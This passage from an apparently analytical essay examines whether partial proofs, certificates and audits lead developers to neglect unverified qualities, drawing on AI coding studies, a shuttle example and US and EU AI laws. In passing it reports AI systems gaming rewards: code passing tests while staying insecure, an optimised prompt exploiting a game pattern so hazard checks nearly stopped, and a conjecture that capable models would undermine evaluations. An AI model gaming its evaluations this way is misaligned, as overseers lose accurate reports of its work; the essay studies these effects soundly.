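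An evaluated dimension with an index below 1 can get too much effort, contrary to the corollary, which states that it gets too little. With both true values at 1, r = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, detection has an index of 0.95 but gets 78 percent of the effort, when the ideal is 50 percent.

A corrected version is still useful. With the square-root function, effort divided by ideal effort is proportional to the square of the index. In the example with values of 1 and 4, detection gets about six times its ideal share of 6 percent, while distance gets about two-thirds of its ideal 94 percent. The index therefore ranks dimensions by their effort relative to the ideal, not by their total effort.

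But the shuttle's developer can't use the index to decide which unmeasured quality to worry about, because it is 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension. The index may also be harder to compute than the paper suggests. A developer can calculate how a reward model's score responds to small changes in its input, but that input is text or images, and someone must still work out how to measure "security" or "distance accuracy" in them.

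### Linked qualities and growing numbers of tools

The model assumes that effort on one dimension improves quality only on that dimension. In practice, a pedestrian detector that learns the outline of a body may also judge distance better. If each unit of detection quality adds half a unit of distance quality, then at λ = 0.5 distance quality falls 14 percent below its ideal level, instead of 37 percent. Wang and Huang were therefore right that such links weaken the distortion without removing it.

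This holds quite generally because the model maximizes the designer's total plus an extra reward for detection. Compared with the ideal division, the extra reward can only raise detection and lower the total, so distance quality can't improve. But this argument starts from the best division of a fixed effort budget. Real training usually starts from a model that does many things badly, so it can improve both qualities. The budget may also grow. With two and a half times as much effort, a model with an 80/20 split would give distance as much effort as the ideal division of the original budget.

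Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 91 percent of all dimensions with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100.

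Whether the loss grows as the evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions depends on how the designer sets the rewards. With equal values, r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 5.7 percent when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions but only 0.5 percent when it covers one in a hundred, because so few covered dimensions attract extra effort. If the designer instead concentrates the same total reward on the covered dimensions, r is 3 in the first case and 100 in the second, and the loss grows from 18 to 80 percent. Counting dimensions also leaves out how much each one matters. Wang and Huang suggest testing their prediction by giving the same model different numbers of tools, but haven't done so.

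A single overall score would cause no distortion if it exactly tracked the designer's total value, which is also a single number. Wang and Huang count any single score as only one evaluated dimension, but the distortion depends on which qualities change the score. They mention formal verification as a setting where evaluation might cover every dimension. That could be true of a small program with a complete specification, but the shuttle's braking proof leaves out distance accuracy.

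Finally, Wang and Huang conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable models would begin to undermine the evaluation itself.

### Programs that pass their tests

Software is a good place to look for neglected quality, because automatic tests check whether a program works and researchers can separately check whether it is secure or easy to maintain. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 measured a quality other than the one the technique targeted. Kadam also tested thirteen current models. On SusVibes, a set of tasks from real software projects, the strongest models wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. On an earlier benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the best agent produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8 percent of the time, according to *The Balkanization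 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

As with the bugs in verified software, these figures alone don't show that effort shifted. Among the thirteen models in Kadam's study, the more capable ones also wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not more efficient code. This is evidence against a large shift of effort, unless developers had also trained the models for security.

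The research organization METR found a similar mixture. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests, after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged changes by human programmers. The most recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

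Comparisons of the same model with and without test feedback are more informative. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), AI agents wrote programs that handle internet traffic. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web-traffic programs succeeded 25 percent of the time when it had no tests, and 42 percent of the time when it could revise its code until it passed every test, which it did. Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that passed every test for reassembling split messages, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with conclusive results succeeded. The programs did not implement a rule about overlapping pieces that was in the instructions. In a different setup, the same model wrote the missing check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. The samples are small, but Kimi-2.6 clearly could write the safer program.

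Asking a coding agent for security can also mean that fewer of its programs work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) gave 48 tasks, five times each, to the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet-5.5. When a prompt that stressed function also asked for security, the share of programs that worked fell from 94.2 to 88.8 percent, while the share that were secure rose from 87.1 to 91.2 percent. The share that were both rose only slightly, from 86.7 to 87.9 percent. The two qualities seem to compete, although the drop in working programs is about 13 of 240 sessions.

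Rewarding an automatic measure of quality can worsen aspects of quality that it doesn't capture. Kadam tested a technique in which a model revises its code until an analysis program reports fewer problems. The reported problems decreased, but a separate judge rated the code lower for every model. On two models, the technique also reduced the share of correct answers on HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems, by up to 9.94 percentage points. But the models had probably seen those problems in training, and on contests held after their training ended, no technique measurably changed correctness.

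### Experiments that changed the training

In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three small models on 200 programming problems, whereas the studies of prompts and feedback leave the model itself unchanged. One version of each model was rewarded for passing tests and formatting its answer correctly. The other was also rewarded for quality, which a program scored by looking for flaws in security, maintainability, reliability and speed.

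| Model | Quality without and with the quality reward | Correctness without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 and 0.878 | 0.567 and 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 and 0.894 | 0.601 and 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 and 0.864 | 0.305 and 0.217 |

Human reviewers, who didn't know which version had written which program, preferred the Qwen model with the quality reward in 78.6 percent of 159 comparisons. Its higher scores therefore did not come only from exploiting flaws in the scoring program.

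With a fixed budget, a new reward for quality should draw effort away from correctness. This happened only in OLMo, the smallest model. The other two did at least as well on both, so the two goals either didn't compete or competed too weakly to outweigh the benefits of the extra training signal. But the experiment only compared two kinds of training, so it can't show whether rewarding tests alone made quality worse than it was before training.

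*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after training that rewarded correct answers in mathematics or programming. On five sets of harmful requests, the trained models were as safe as before or safer. Safety did not decline even though it was not rewarded, but this result is fairly easy to obtain because refusing a harmful request has little to do with solving a math problem. Security and correctness in the same program are more likely to compete.

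*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes tests of verified compiler software written entirely by AI agents. The tests found no sign that these agents had gamed their rewards, though they did expose defects, which other agents repaired. Unproved parts can also suffer in other ways, however, and the software was not compared with an unverified compiler.

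### What "effort" means for a model

The word fits best when a model must give something up to do careful work. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which a model could earn a sure reward for itself or incur a fee to learn about a hidden hazard and warn its partner. Checking always helped the team, but with a fee of 0.1, the model that checked gained only if it received more than 45 percent of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like the agent in an economics textbook. Across the range of fees, it never checked when its share was just too small for checking to benefit it, and always checked when its share was just large enough. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so reduced its own reward, even though it calculated the payoffs correctly. Both models faced the same incentives, so a model's existing motives matter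 a great deal.

Malenfant then used an automatic method to improve the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, judging each version by the game's overall score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but the rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The hidden hazard had always been the option that looked most valuable, and the new prompt exploited this pattern. After Malenfant removed the pattern, success dropped to 12.5 percent. Reversing it reduced success to zero. A developer who saw only the first success rates would have thought the system perfectly safe, although it had almost stopped checking for hazards.

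Computing time is also limited, so a coding agent that uses its allowance to fix failed tests has less left to look for security holes. However, *DualGauge* (2025) audited failed programs and found that the agents' own tests often missed the same requirements as their code. More time on those tests would have done little for security.

In other cases, talk of effort is misleading. A model doesn't get tired, and Kimi-2.6's missing check would have taken only a short routine. A model may also do poor work because it lacks skill, rather than because it gave something else priority. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined AI-written repairs for security flaws, which scored 0.832 out of 1 for keeping the program working and 0.251 for removing the flaw. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gave partial credit for function but not for security. The study found no trade-off between function and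 security. Most of the failed repairs used the wrong strategy, which suggests that the models lacked skill.

Training can also change an unrewarded quality without moving any effort. Cho and colleagues explain that rewards make successful ways of responding more common. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often, and one gives safe results 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, for an average of 80 percent. If the less safe approach passes more tests and training raises its share to 80 percent, the average falls to 74 percent. If both pass equally often, the rewards favor neither, and the average stays the same. The effect on safety depends on whether the approaches that pass more tests are also the safer ones among those the model already uses.

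The shuttle's developer can study the pedestrian model more easily than an economist can study a firm. To find out which of these descriptions fits the model, the developer can train copies that differ only in how strongly detection is rewarded, then measure each copy's distance errors at night, in rain and on crowded pavements. If the errors grow with the reward, the developer can add distance accuracy to the score and measure how much detection suffers. If the errors shrink as the reward grows, the two tasks probably draw on the same skills, and a stronger reward for detection also makes the braking proof's assumption about distance more likely to hold.

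## Whether a partial proof leads organizations to neglect the rest of an AI system

A developer can train several copies of the pedestrian model and compare them. Nobody can do that with a shuttle company, so it takes more argument to decide whether a braking certificate leads the company to neglect its sensors. The case for neglect has four premises:

1. Work on the proved and unproved parts competes for the same people, money or attention.
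2. The certificate brings a reward large enough to make the company do extra work on the proved part.
3. The unproved parts matter to safety, and outsiders can hardly observe them.
4. Liability, reputation and professional motive don't make up the difference.

If all four are true, the company will put less effort into the unproved parts than it would have without the certificate.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, competition and reward are enough to make the company take less care with its sensors, provided it was taking some care to begin with. The last two premises explain why nobody corrects this decline and why it hurts passengers.

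### Where each premise is weakest

A proof can free people for other work, which counts against the premise that proofs compete with other safety work for effort. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees for only some modules of a system can reduce how much people must actively control. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the cost of proofs should fall with repetition because developers can reuse specifications and proof methods, whereas they must pay for thorough testing again with each new system.

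The time savings may come late, however. Suppose proof tools take 10,000 hours to develop and 100 hours to apply to each new vehicle model, while equivalent testing takes 1,000 hours per model. Proofs then save time overall only from the twelfth model on. A company with one shuttle model would spend far more hours on proofs than on equivalent testing, which may leave less time for work on its sensors.

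The neglect argument assumes that organizations are rewarded for a proof, but this premise is currently weak for AI because few customers or regulators insist on one. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them. Developers would then need a certificate to enter the market, which would strengthen the neglect argument.

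A proof at least forces a company to write down its assumptions, so outsiders can see them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that regulators can challenge explicit ones. But knowing that a proof assumes accurate sensors doesn't tell an airport whether the sensors are accurate.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can learn about "credence attributes" by collecting many observations, but they need inside information to learn about "Potemkin attributes". The shuttle's rate of sensor errors is a credence attribute, while how hard an engineer looked into an odd reading is a Potemkin attribute.

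One objection to the last premise is that a fatal crash could ruin the company, and its engineers don't want to kill anyone. Cihon and colleagues also cite studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies tended to have real environmental practices and better environmental results. This counts against the idea that certified companies comply only on paper. But the studies are weak evidence about anything the certificate left out, because they found correlations and measured roughly what the certificate was meant to improve.

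Fear of ruin is also a limited incentive. A company worth $20 million can pay at most a fifth of the damages for a $100 million accident, so it has too little reason to prevent one even if the courts always find it liable. The people who decide on upkeep may also have left their jobs before the accident happens, as the consultants at BP's refinery reported. Professional motivation probably keeps the sensors in better condition, but nonprofit nursing homes still shifted effort when the government published some of their scores.

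### A certificate for the pedestrian detector

The braking proof doesn't cover perception, but a different kind of certificate might. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, proposed one for neural networks and used automatic emergency braking as their example. A regulator would first set a maximum acceptable failure probability, δ, and a perturbation domain, ε, which is the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, under which the network must keep giving the right answer.

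The developer would then test the network in four steps.

1. Take an image in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, and make many randomly disturbed copies within ε.
2. For each copy, record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, transforming them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
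4. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no higher than δ.

An independent body could repeat the test without seeing inside the network, which is an advantage over relying on a developer's own assurances. But the braking case is only an illustration and has no measured results.

For emergency braking, Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, the figure aviation uses for critical functions such as flight control. They divide δ among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise, weighting each condition's failure probability by how often the condition occurs.

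The test starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. Suppose the network misses 2 percent of pedestrians in clear, undisturbed images, and a disturbance makes it miss one in a million of the rest. The test estimates only the one-in-a-million rate, but the shuttle would still miss about 2 percent of pedestrians. A regulator would need a separate test of ordinary accuracy to detect those misses.

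The test also leaves out distance, so a shuttle could have both certificates and still hit someone whose distance it had misjudged. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, conditions outside ε and situations unlike those in the test data. They also warn that if ε is badly chosen, a certificate could show compliance with a flawed measure instead of safety.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would demand an enormous amount of testing. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the number of images in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99 percent confidence, it gives

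ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

At a billion images a second, the test would take about 73 years. A million images would give a margin of about 0.15 percent. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and other statistical methods need fewer images. Even so, a regulator would probably have to accept a much larger δ.

The bell curve is another weak point. In one test on a language model, the method estimated robustness at 94.44 percent when the exact figure was 94.61 percent. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

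If the scores don't follow a bell curve, the developer may narrow ε to conditions where they do and flag the rest as uncertified. This is honest as long as buyers read the flag. But a company that profits from passing has a reason to prefer conditions its network handles well and to work on those first.

Levy and Perl also suggest that courts might one day use the certified failure rate as a benchmark, although they leave the details of liability to others. A court could ask whether the failure fell within the certified conditions, rather than accept a pass as a defense in every case. The company would then still have reason to work on missed pedestrians and misjudged distances.

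### The uncovered parts, one by one

For each part of the shuttle that the braking certificate doesn't cover, the table assumes that the certificate is valuable and requires extra work. Each of these parts clearly matters to safety, so the middle column shows only whether outsiders can see the part. The last column is relevant to liability because a company has more to fear from a fault that investigators can trace.

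| Uncovered part | Does it compete with proof work? | Can outsiders observe it? | Could investigators trace a crash to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables the world model omits | Yes, and adding them can break the proof | Yes, if experts can read the model | Yes, but the company may say nobody foresaw them |
| Perception | Mostly for money | Partly, through independent tests | Often, from recordings |
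| Errors in the specification | Yes, for the same specialists | Yes, if experts can read it | Yes |
| Interface code | Yes, for the same programmers | Only with access to the code | Often, from logs |
| Maintenance | Only for money, and hardly at all if another company does it | Poorly | Yes, from worn parts |
| Remote supervision | Only for money | Staffing yes, attention no | Partly |

Omitted variables fit the argument best, because including a variable makes the proof take longer to write and may also force an unwelcome change to the product. Suppose a wet road lowers the shuttle's braking rate from 3 to 2 meters per second squared. To be proven safe in rain, the shuttle must brake for anything within 9.6 meters instead of 6.6, so it will stop more often for harmless objects. A company that wants a quick certificate and a smooth ride might leave rain out. If the model is published, an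 expert could notice the omission, so this kind of neglect would be fairly easy to correct.

Perception engineers usually have different skills from people who write proofs, so a company can't easily move people between the two jobs, but it can cut the perception engineers' budget for cameras or test drives. A test like Levy and Perl's would let outsiders observe part of these engineers' work, which would give the company a reason to protect that part. The accuracy of distance estimates might still suffer.

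The people who write a specification are often the people who must finish the proof, so time spent questioning the specification delays the certificate. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that AI systems will find it much harder to exploit a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must hold in every case. But the proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification omits standing passengers, an AI agent can supply a valid proof for a vehicle controller that throws them to the floor.

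Reviewers can reduce this danger but not remove it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) studies whether language models can fix real software problems with machine-checked proofs. It used a panel of language models to audit the specifications, and it describes the panel's verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

Interface code fits the argument's conditions well if it is secret. The programmers who connect the controller to the sensors probably also help with the proof, and an airport can't inspect their work. The libcrux faults arose in this kind of code, although nobody has shown that verification caused them. *SWE-Proof* relies on a similar unproved link, between the version of a program that the checker verified and the version that runs. Its researchers tested that link by running the programs, feeding them altered inputs and trying to break them. A company with a secret product has less reason to do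 such tests than these researchers, who were publishing their evidence for others to attack.

The premise that tasks compete for the same effort mostly fails for maintenance. Mechanics don't write proofs, and the airport's own contractor may maintain the brakes, in which case the maker's certification work takes none of the contractor's time. The contractor might relax after hearing about the proof, but that would be risk compensation rather than multitask moral hazard.

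Poor maintenance can nevertheless undermine a certificate even if nobody alters the certified software. Suppose Levy and Perl's budget of 10⁻⁹ applies, and the network fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour when a lens is scratched. If lenses are scratched 1 percent of the time, this uses half the budget. If the operator replaces them less often and the share rises to 10 percent, scratches alone use five times the budget. The certificate holder needs some way to make the operator keep replacing lenses.

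Remote supervisors don't compete with proof engineers for working hours either, but cutting them is an obvious way to save on wages. Levy and Perl argue that responsibility should move to the developer because people supervise fast automated systems poorly and tend to trust them too much. Supervisors may catch less than operators hope, but they still back up the sensors, so the braking proof alone doesn't justify dismissing them.

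### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly argued that proofs can't cover enough of the world, rather than that proofs lead organizations to neglect the rest of a system. They argue that a proof concerns symbols, and that the link between those symbols and a physical machine always depends on measurement. Formal verification ruled out certain design errors in the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely. According to the critics, accurate models of human bodies, or of how people will react to a chatbot's answers, are much further out of reach than a model of a landing computer.

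Advocates reply that nobody needs to prove things about arbitrary systems. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) recommends building a system from the start so that its safety has a proof. The paper also lists four conditions for a proof to guarantee the safety of the deployed system, including a sound proof checker and a model that adequately describes that system. The critics would accept most of this, but they doubt that anyone can meet the condition about the model except for fairly simple machines.

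Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, because human behavior is hard to predict, the model can include a whole set of possible behaviors, and the proof must then hold for each of them. This avoids guessing what a pedestrian will do, but it can be restrictive. At 6 meters per second, the shuttle needs 6 meters to stop after it starts braking. If the model allows someone to step out 3 meters ahead, no braking rule can pass at that speed. The company must either slow the shuttle to about 3.9 meters per second wherever this could happen or exclude the possibility from the model. Excluding it is easier for the company but leaves the pedestrian in danger.

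There is also a theoretical reason not to expect complete coverage. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behavior once the behaviors are complex enough. A company can restrict a shuttle to simple maneuvers that have proofs, but a company that wants its vehicle to do more will have a commercial reason to leave some behavior outside the certificate.

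Both sides also recognize that a proof may describe the wrong machine. The critics expect that outsiders would need repeated physical inspections to confirm that a certified device matches its proof. ARIA, which funds research on such proofs, lists as an open problem how to give a regulator good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system in question. If they are right, a valid proof creates a need for more inspection. The neglect argument is about whether anyone would pay for that inspection.

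Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors and backup systems alongside a proof, so a developer who followed their advice would have to spend money on some of the unproved parts. The neglect argument applies to a developer who adopts the proof and collects the reward but skips the monitors and backup systems.

Some evidence suggests that partial proofs are worth having even in physical machines. ARIA cites an American military research program in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence about the components, but it doesn't show how carefully the engineers treated the rest of each system.

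### When AI writes the proofs and finds the bugs

AI could remove much of the competition between proof work and other work. In the earlier example, a certificate that required 1.33 units of covered effort cut the company's sensor care from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose AI halves the human effort the certificate requires, to 0.67. The company was already willing to do that much without a certificate, so it can keep its sensor care at 0.67.

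If the regulator responds by doubling the number of requirements, the company again needs 1.33 units of effort and sensor care falls back to 0.33. This could still be a good outcome, because passengers get twice as many proved requirements for the same loss of sensor care.

Making proofs cheaper does not stop buyers from trusting them too much. If a proof leads buyers to stop asking about sensors, the company has less reason to maintain them, however little work the proof took. Proofs that cost a few hundred dollars could also become so common that buyers stop checking what each one covers.

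Competition for effort may also reappear among reviewers. ARIA expects that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. Suppose a company has two safety engineers who can each spend 30 hours a week on review, and each new specification takes three hours to read properly. Twenty specifications a week will use all of their review time. If the same engineers also review the sensor tests, reading specifications will take time away from that work, as proving did before.

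AI that finds bugs can help outsiders discover flaws they would otherwise miss. Claude found a missing check in lean-zip through a search that few customers would have paid a specialist to do. Developers who expect such searches have a reason to look for bugs first.

For example, suppose a company can save $50,000 by not reviewing its interface code, but repairs and lost sales will cost it $200,000 if an outsider finds a serious fault there. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected loss is $20,000, so the company saves money by skipping the review. If the chance is above 25 percent, the review costs less than the expected loss. The company can also use the same AI tools to review its code, which lowers the cost of the review and further reduces the incentive to skip it.

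This depends on access. Outsiders can search public code freely and probe some products without the code, but no program can inspect the brake pads or detect whether a supervisor is paying attention. AI will therefore probably do most to weaken the argument that a partial proof leads to neglect in interface code, where that argument is now fairly strong. Maintenance and supervision will remain hard to observe, but they compete with proof work only for money.

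### What the law rewards

None of the main AI laws rewards a mathematical proof as such. The American state laws cover developers of the largest AI models, so they probably wouldn't apply to the shuttle company. They still show which kinds of safety work a legislature can reward and which it tends to leave out.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally. A developer therefore can't satisfy the law by working on one well-measured or proven component and ignoring the rest.

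The kinds of harm it covers are narrower. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a model gave a thousand people dangerous medical advice one at a time, the harm would fall outside this definition. Work to prevent such harm could compete with the work the framework must describe.

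Because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, it gives them some reason to write vaguely about work that is hard to complete. A developer that promises 200 hours of outside testing and arranges 180 has broken its promise, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised only "appropriate" outside testing. However, the law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

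Other duties apply when an incident occurs, whichever part of the system was at fault. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This gives them a reason, though probably a modest one, to care about parts that nobody has tested. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the law's threshold of $500 million. The amendments also made summaries of risks from internal use confidential, so customers can't reward a developer for managing those risks well.

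New York's RAISE Act now resembles the California law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment kept most of the transparency requirements, adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. California's law has the same sentence. A general duty of this kind would protect the parts of an AI system that a proof does not cover, but in both laws the sentence appears in the legislature's statement of intent.

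Illinois has gone furthest toward rewarding safety work that outsiders can check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required similar audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

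An audit makes it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and then ignore it, but it also increases the reward for whatever the auditor examines. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists much the same topics as California's law, so a good auditor would look at a wide range of work. But an auditor can more easily confirm that a developer held a review meeting than judge whether anyone there thought carefully. If effort shifts under the Illinois law, it will more likely shift toward documented procedures than toward proofs.

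The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the shuttle's situation, because it requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. As Levy and Perl describe it, the Act requires risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, and regulators continue to monitor products afterward. So it doesn't reward only what a developer can prove or measure. (The European Commission proposed amendments in 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.)

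Levy and Perl complain that the Act doesn't specify what evidence is good enough, and legal scholars they cite object that companies largely certify themselves. A statistical certificate would fill part of this gap with a number that others can check. The assessor would have one precise figure for robustness alongside much vaguer documents about risk management and oversight. A company that expected the assessor to concentrate on the figure would have a reason to concentrate on it too.

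### The missing evidence from AI developers

The evidence for neglect comes from factories, nursing homes, a refinery and software libraries. None of it shows how an AI developer's safety staff worked before and after someone began to certify or audit part of their work. The claim that AI developers have moved safety work toward what others test is therefore an inference from other industries and may be wrong.

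Organizations can shift money toward provable work for reasons other than a distorted reward. ARIA, for example, decided to move £18 million from specialized AI systems to tools for proofs, though it wasn't seeking a certificate.

The Illinois audits offer a better opportunity to answer the question than the reports that California requires, which needn't include the hours or staff that a developer gives to each kind of safety work. Researchers could ask large developers how much staff time they devote to work that the auditors will examine and to work that they won't, first in 2027, before the audits begin, and again in 2028. Developers below the revenue threshold could serve as a comparison. There are only a few large developers, and all are changing quickly, so even a big shift in staff time might be hard to attribute to the audits. Confidential interviews with staff who moved from one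 kind of work to the other, and with the managers who moved them, would help establish why the staff moved.

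## Certificates that protect what they do not measure

Regulators will have to design certificates before anyone knows how AI developers respond to them. They can protect the parts of a system that a certificate doesn't cover in several ways, but each works against only some causes of neglect. The engineer's cost function, with proof work and sensor care as substitutes (k = 0.5), helps to compare these protections.

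### Weaker rewards for the covered part

The simplest response is to reward the proof less. Removing a bonus of 0.5 raises sensor care by a third of a unit and lowers proof work by two-thirds of a unit. In general, regaining one unit of sensor care this way reduces proof work by 1/k units, so the best bonus fell to zero only when sensor care was worth twice as much per unit as proof work.

If the tasks are complements, a weaker reward backfires, because it reduces both kinds of work.

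A regulator can't reduce the value of a certificate the way it could reduce a bonus, so to weaken the incentive it has to drop some of the requirements that the company must prove. Passengers would then lose protection against the braking faults those proofs would have ruled out. This is reasonable only if the dropped requirements prevent few injuries.

Cutting the bonus may also change engineers' behavior less than expected. Holmström pointed out that employees want to impress their superiors, so even a change in the accounting system can strongly affect what they do. If managers display the number of proved requirements on a screen, engineers may try to raise it even without a bonus. A company can weaken such career incentives by promoting people partly on seniority, but this also weakens their reason to do other work well.

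### Separate teams

Management can keep a strong reward for proofs if the people who earn it are not also responsible for sensors. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied how to divide many small tasks between two equally able workers, each of whom tires according to total working time. They found that only one worker should be responsible for each task, because paying two people for the same result exposes both to the luck that affects it. They also found that one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other should get the easiest to measure. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

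A worker who can move time freely between tasks will drop any that pays less per hour than the others. All the tasks in one job therefore need equally strong rewards, but a strong reward for a noisy measure makes pay depend heavily on luck. Suppose one job has an incentive strength of 1 and the other 0.2, the two tasks' measures have error variances of 0.1 and 4, and each worker's risk aversion, r, is 1. Risk premiums total 0.13 if the worker with weak incentives gets the noisy task, and about 2 if the tasks are swapped.

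Splitting the tasks between engineers helps most when the tasks compete directly (k = 1). If two engineers each do both jobs, management must then pay them a fixed wage, because any bonus for proofs would make them abandon the sensors. Together they do one unit of each task. If one engineer does only proofs and the other only sensors, management can offer a proof bonus of 0.4, which raises proof work to 1.4 and leaves sensor care at 1.

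The case for specialization is weaker when mixing the two jobs is less tiring. With k = 0.5, two engineers who both do both jobs for a bonus of 0.5 produce 2.67 units of proof work and 0.67 of sensor care. Two specialists, one with a proof bonus of 1 and the other on a fixed salary, produce 2 units of proof work and 1 of sensor care. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit, specialization lowers the joint surplus from 4.33 to 3.5, although the sensors get more care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker.

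Specialists may also create problems for each other. *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce* examines salespeople who both make loans and collect repayments. Its fitted model predicts that splitting the two jobs would hurt the lender, because the harm from bad loans would outweigh the gain in efficiency. The paper did not get this result from an actual reorganization, but the shuttle company could have a similar problem. The proof team could make its own work easier by assuming that sensor errors never exceed 0.1 meters, which would leave the sensor team with a standard it can't meet.

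Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that employers can't always separate tasks such as producing output and maintaining quality. Dessein and Santos (2006) found in *Adaptive Organizations* that when specialists' work has to fit together, an organization can limit specialization and improve communication, or have everyone follow a plan agreed in advance. The shuttle's teams could agree on a maximum sensor error of 0.5 meters and require both teams to approve any change. That would keep the proof and the sensors consistent but would also slow the switch to a new radar.

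Someone must also be responsible for the interface code. Its quality is hard to measure, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule would give it to the salaried sensor team, although the proof team knows best what the code must guarantee. *Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale* (Kostic, 2026) describes a similar boundary at Amazon, where engineers use one tool to check C code and another to prove that hand-written assembly is correct. It also explains how the two sets of proofs connect where the languages meet.

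Sharing responsibility sometimes works better than separating it. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, considered measures that each combine two tasks in the wrong proportions. Suppose the company has two shuttles and gives each a single performance score that weights braking work twice as heavily as sensor work, although both are equally valuable. An engineer in charge of one whole shuttle will do too much braking work. If one engineer instead handles the brakes on both shuttles and the other handles the sensors on both, the company can reward each of them for both scores and pay the brake engineer half as much per point. When nobody minds risk, this raises the surplus in Corts's model from 1.8 to 2. But each engineer's pay now depends on luck in two scores, and the advantage disappears once rσ² exceeds about 0.3.

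Corts also found that, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom, dividing the easily measured tasks between the two workers can be better. Workers in Corts's model do nothing without incentive pay, so a sensor engineer on a fixed salary would do no work. The shuttle company should therefore separate the teams only if it trusts its sensor engineers to work well for a fixed salary.

### Limits on other work and minimum standards

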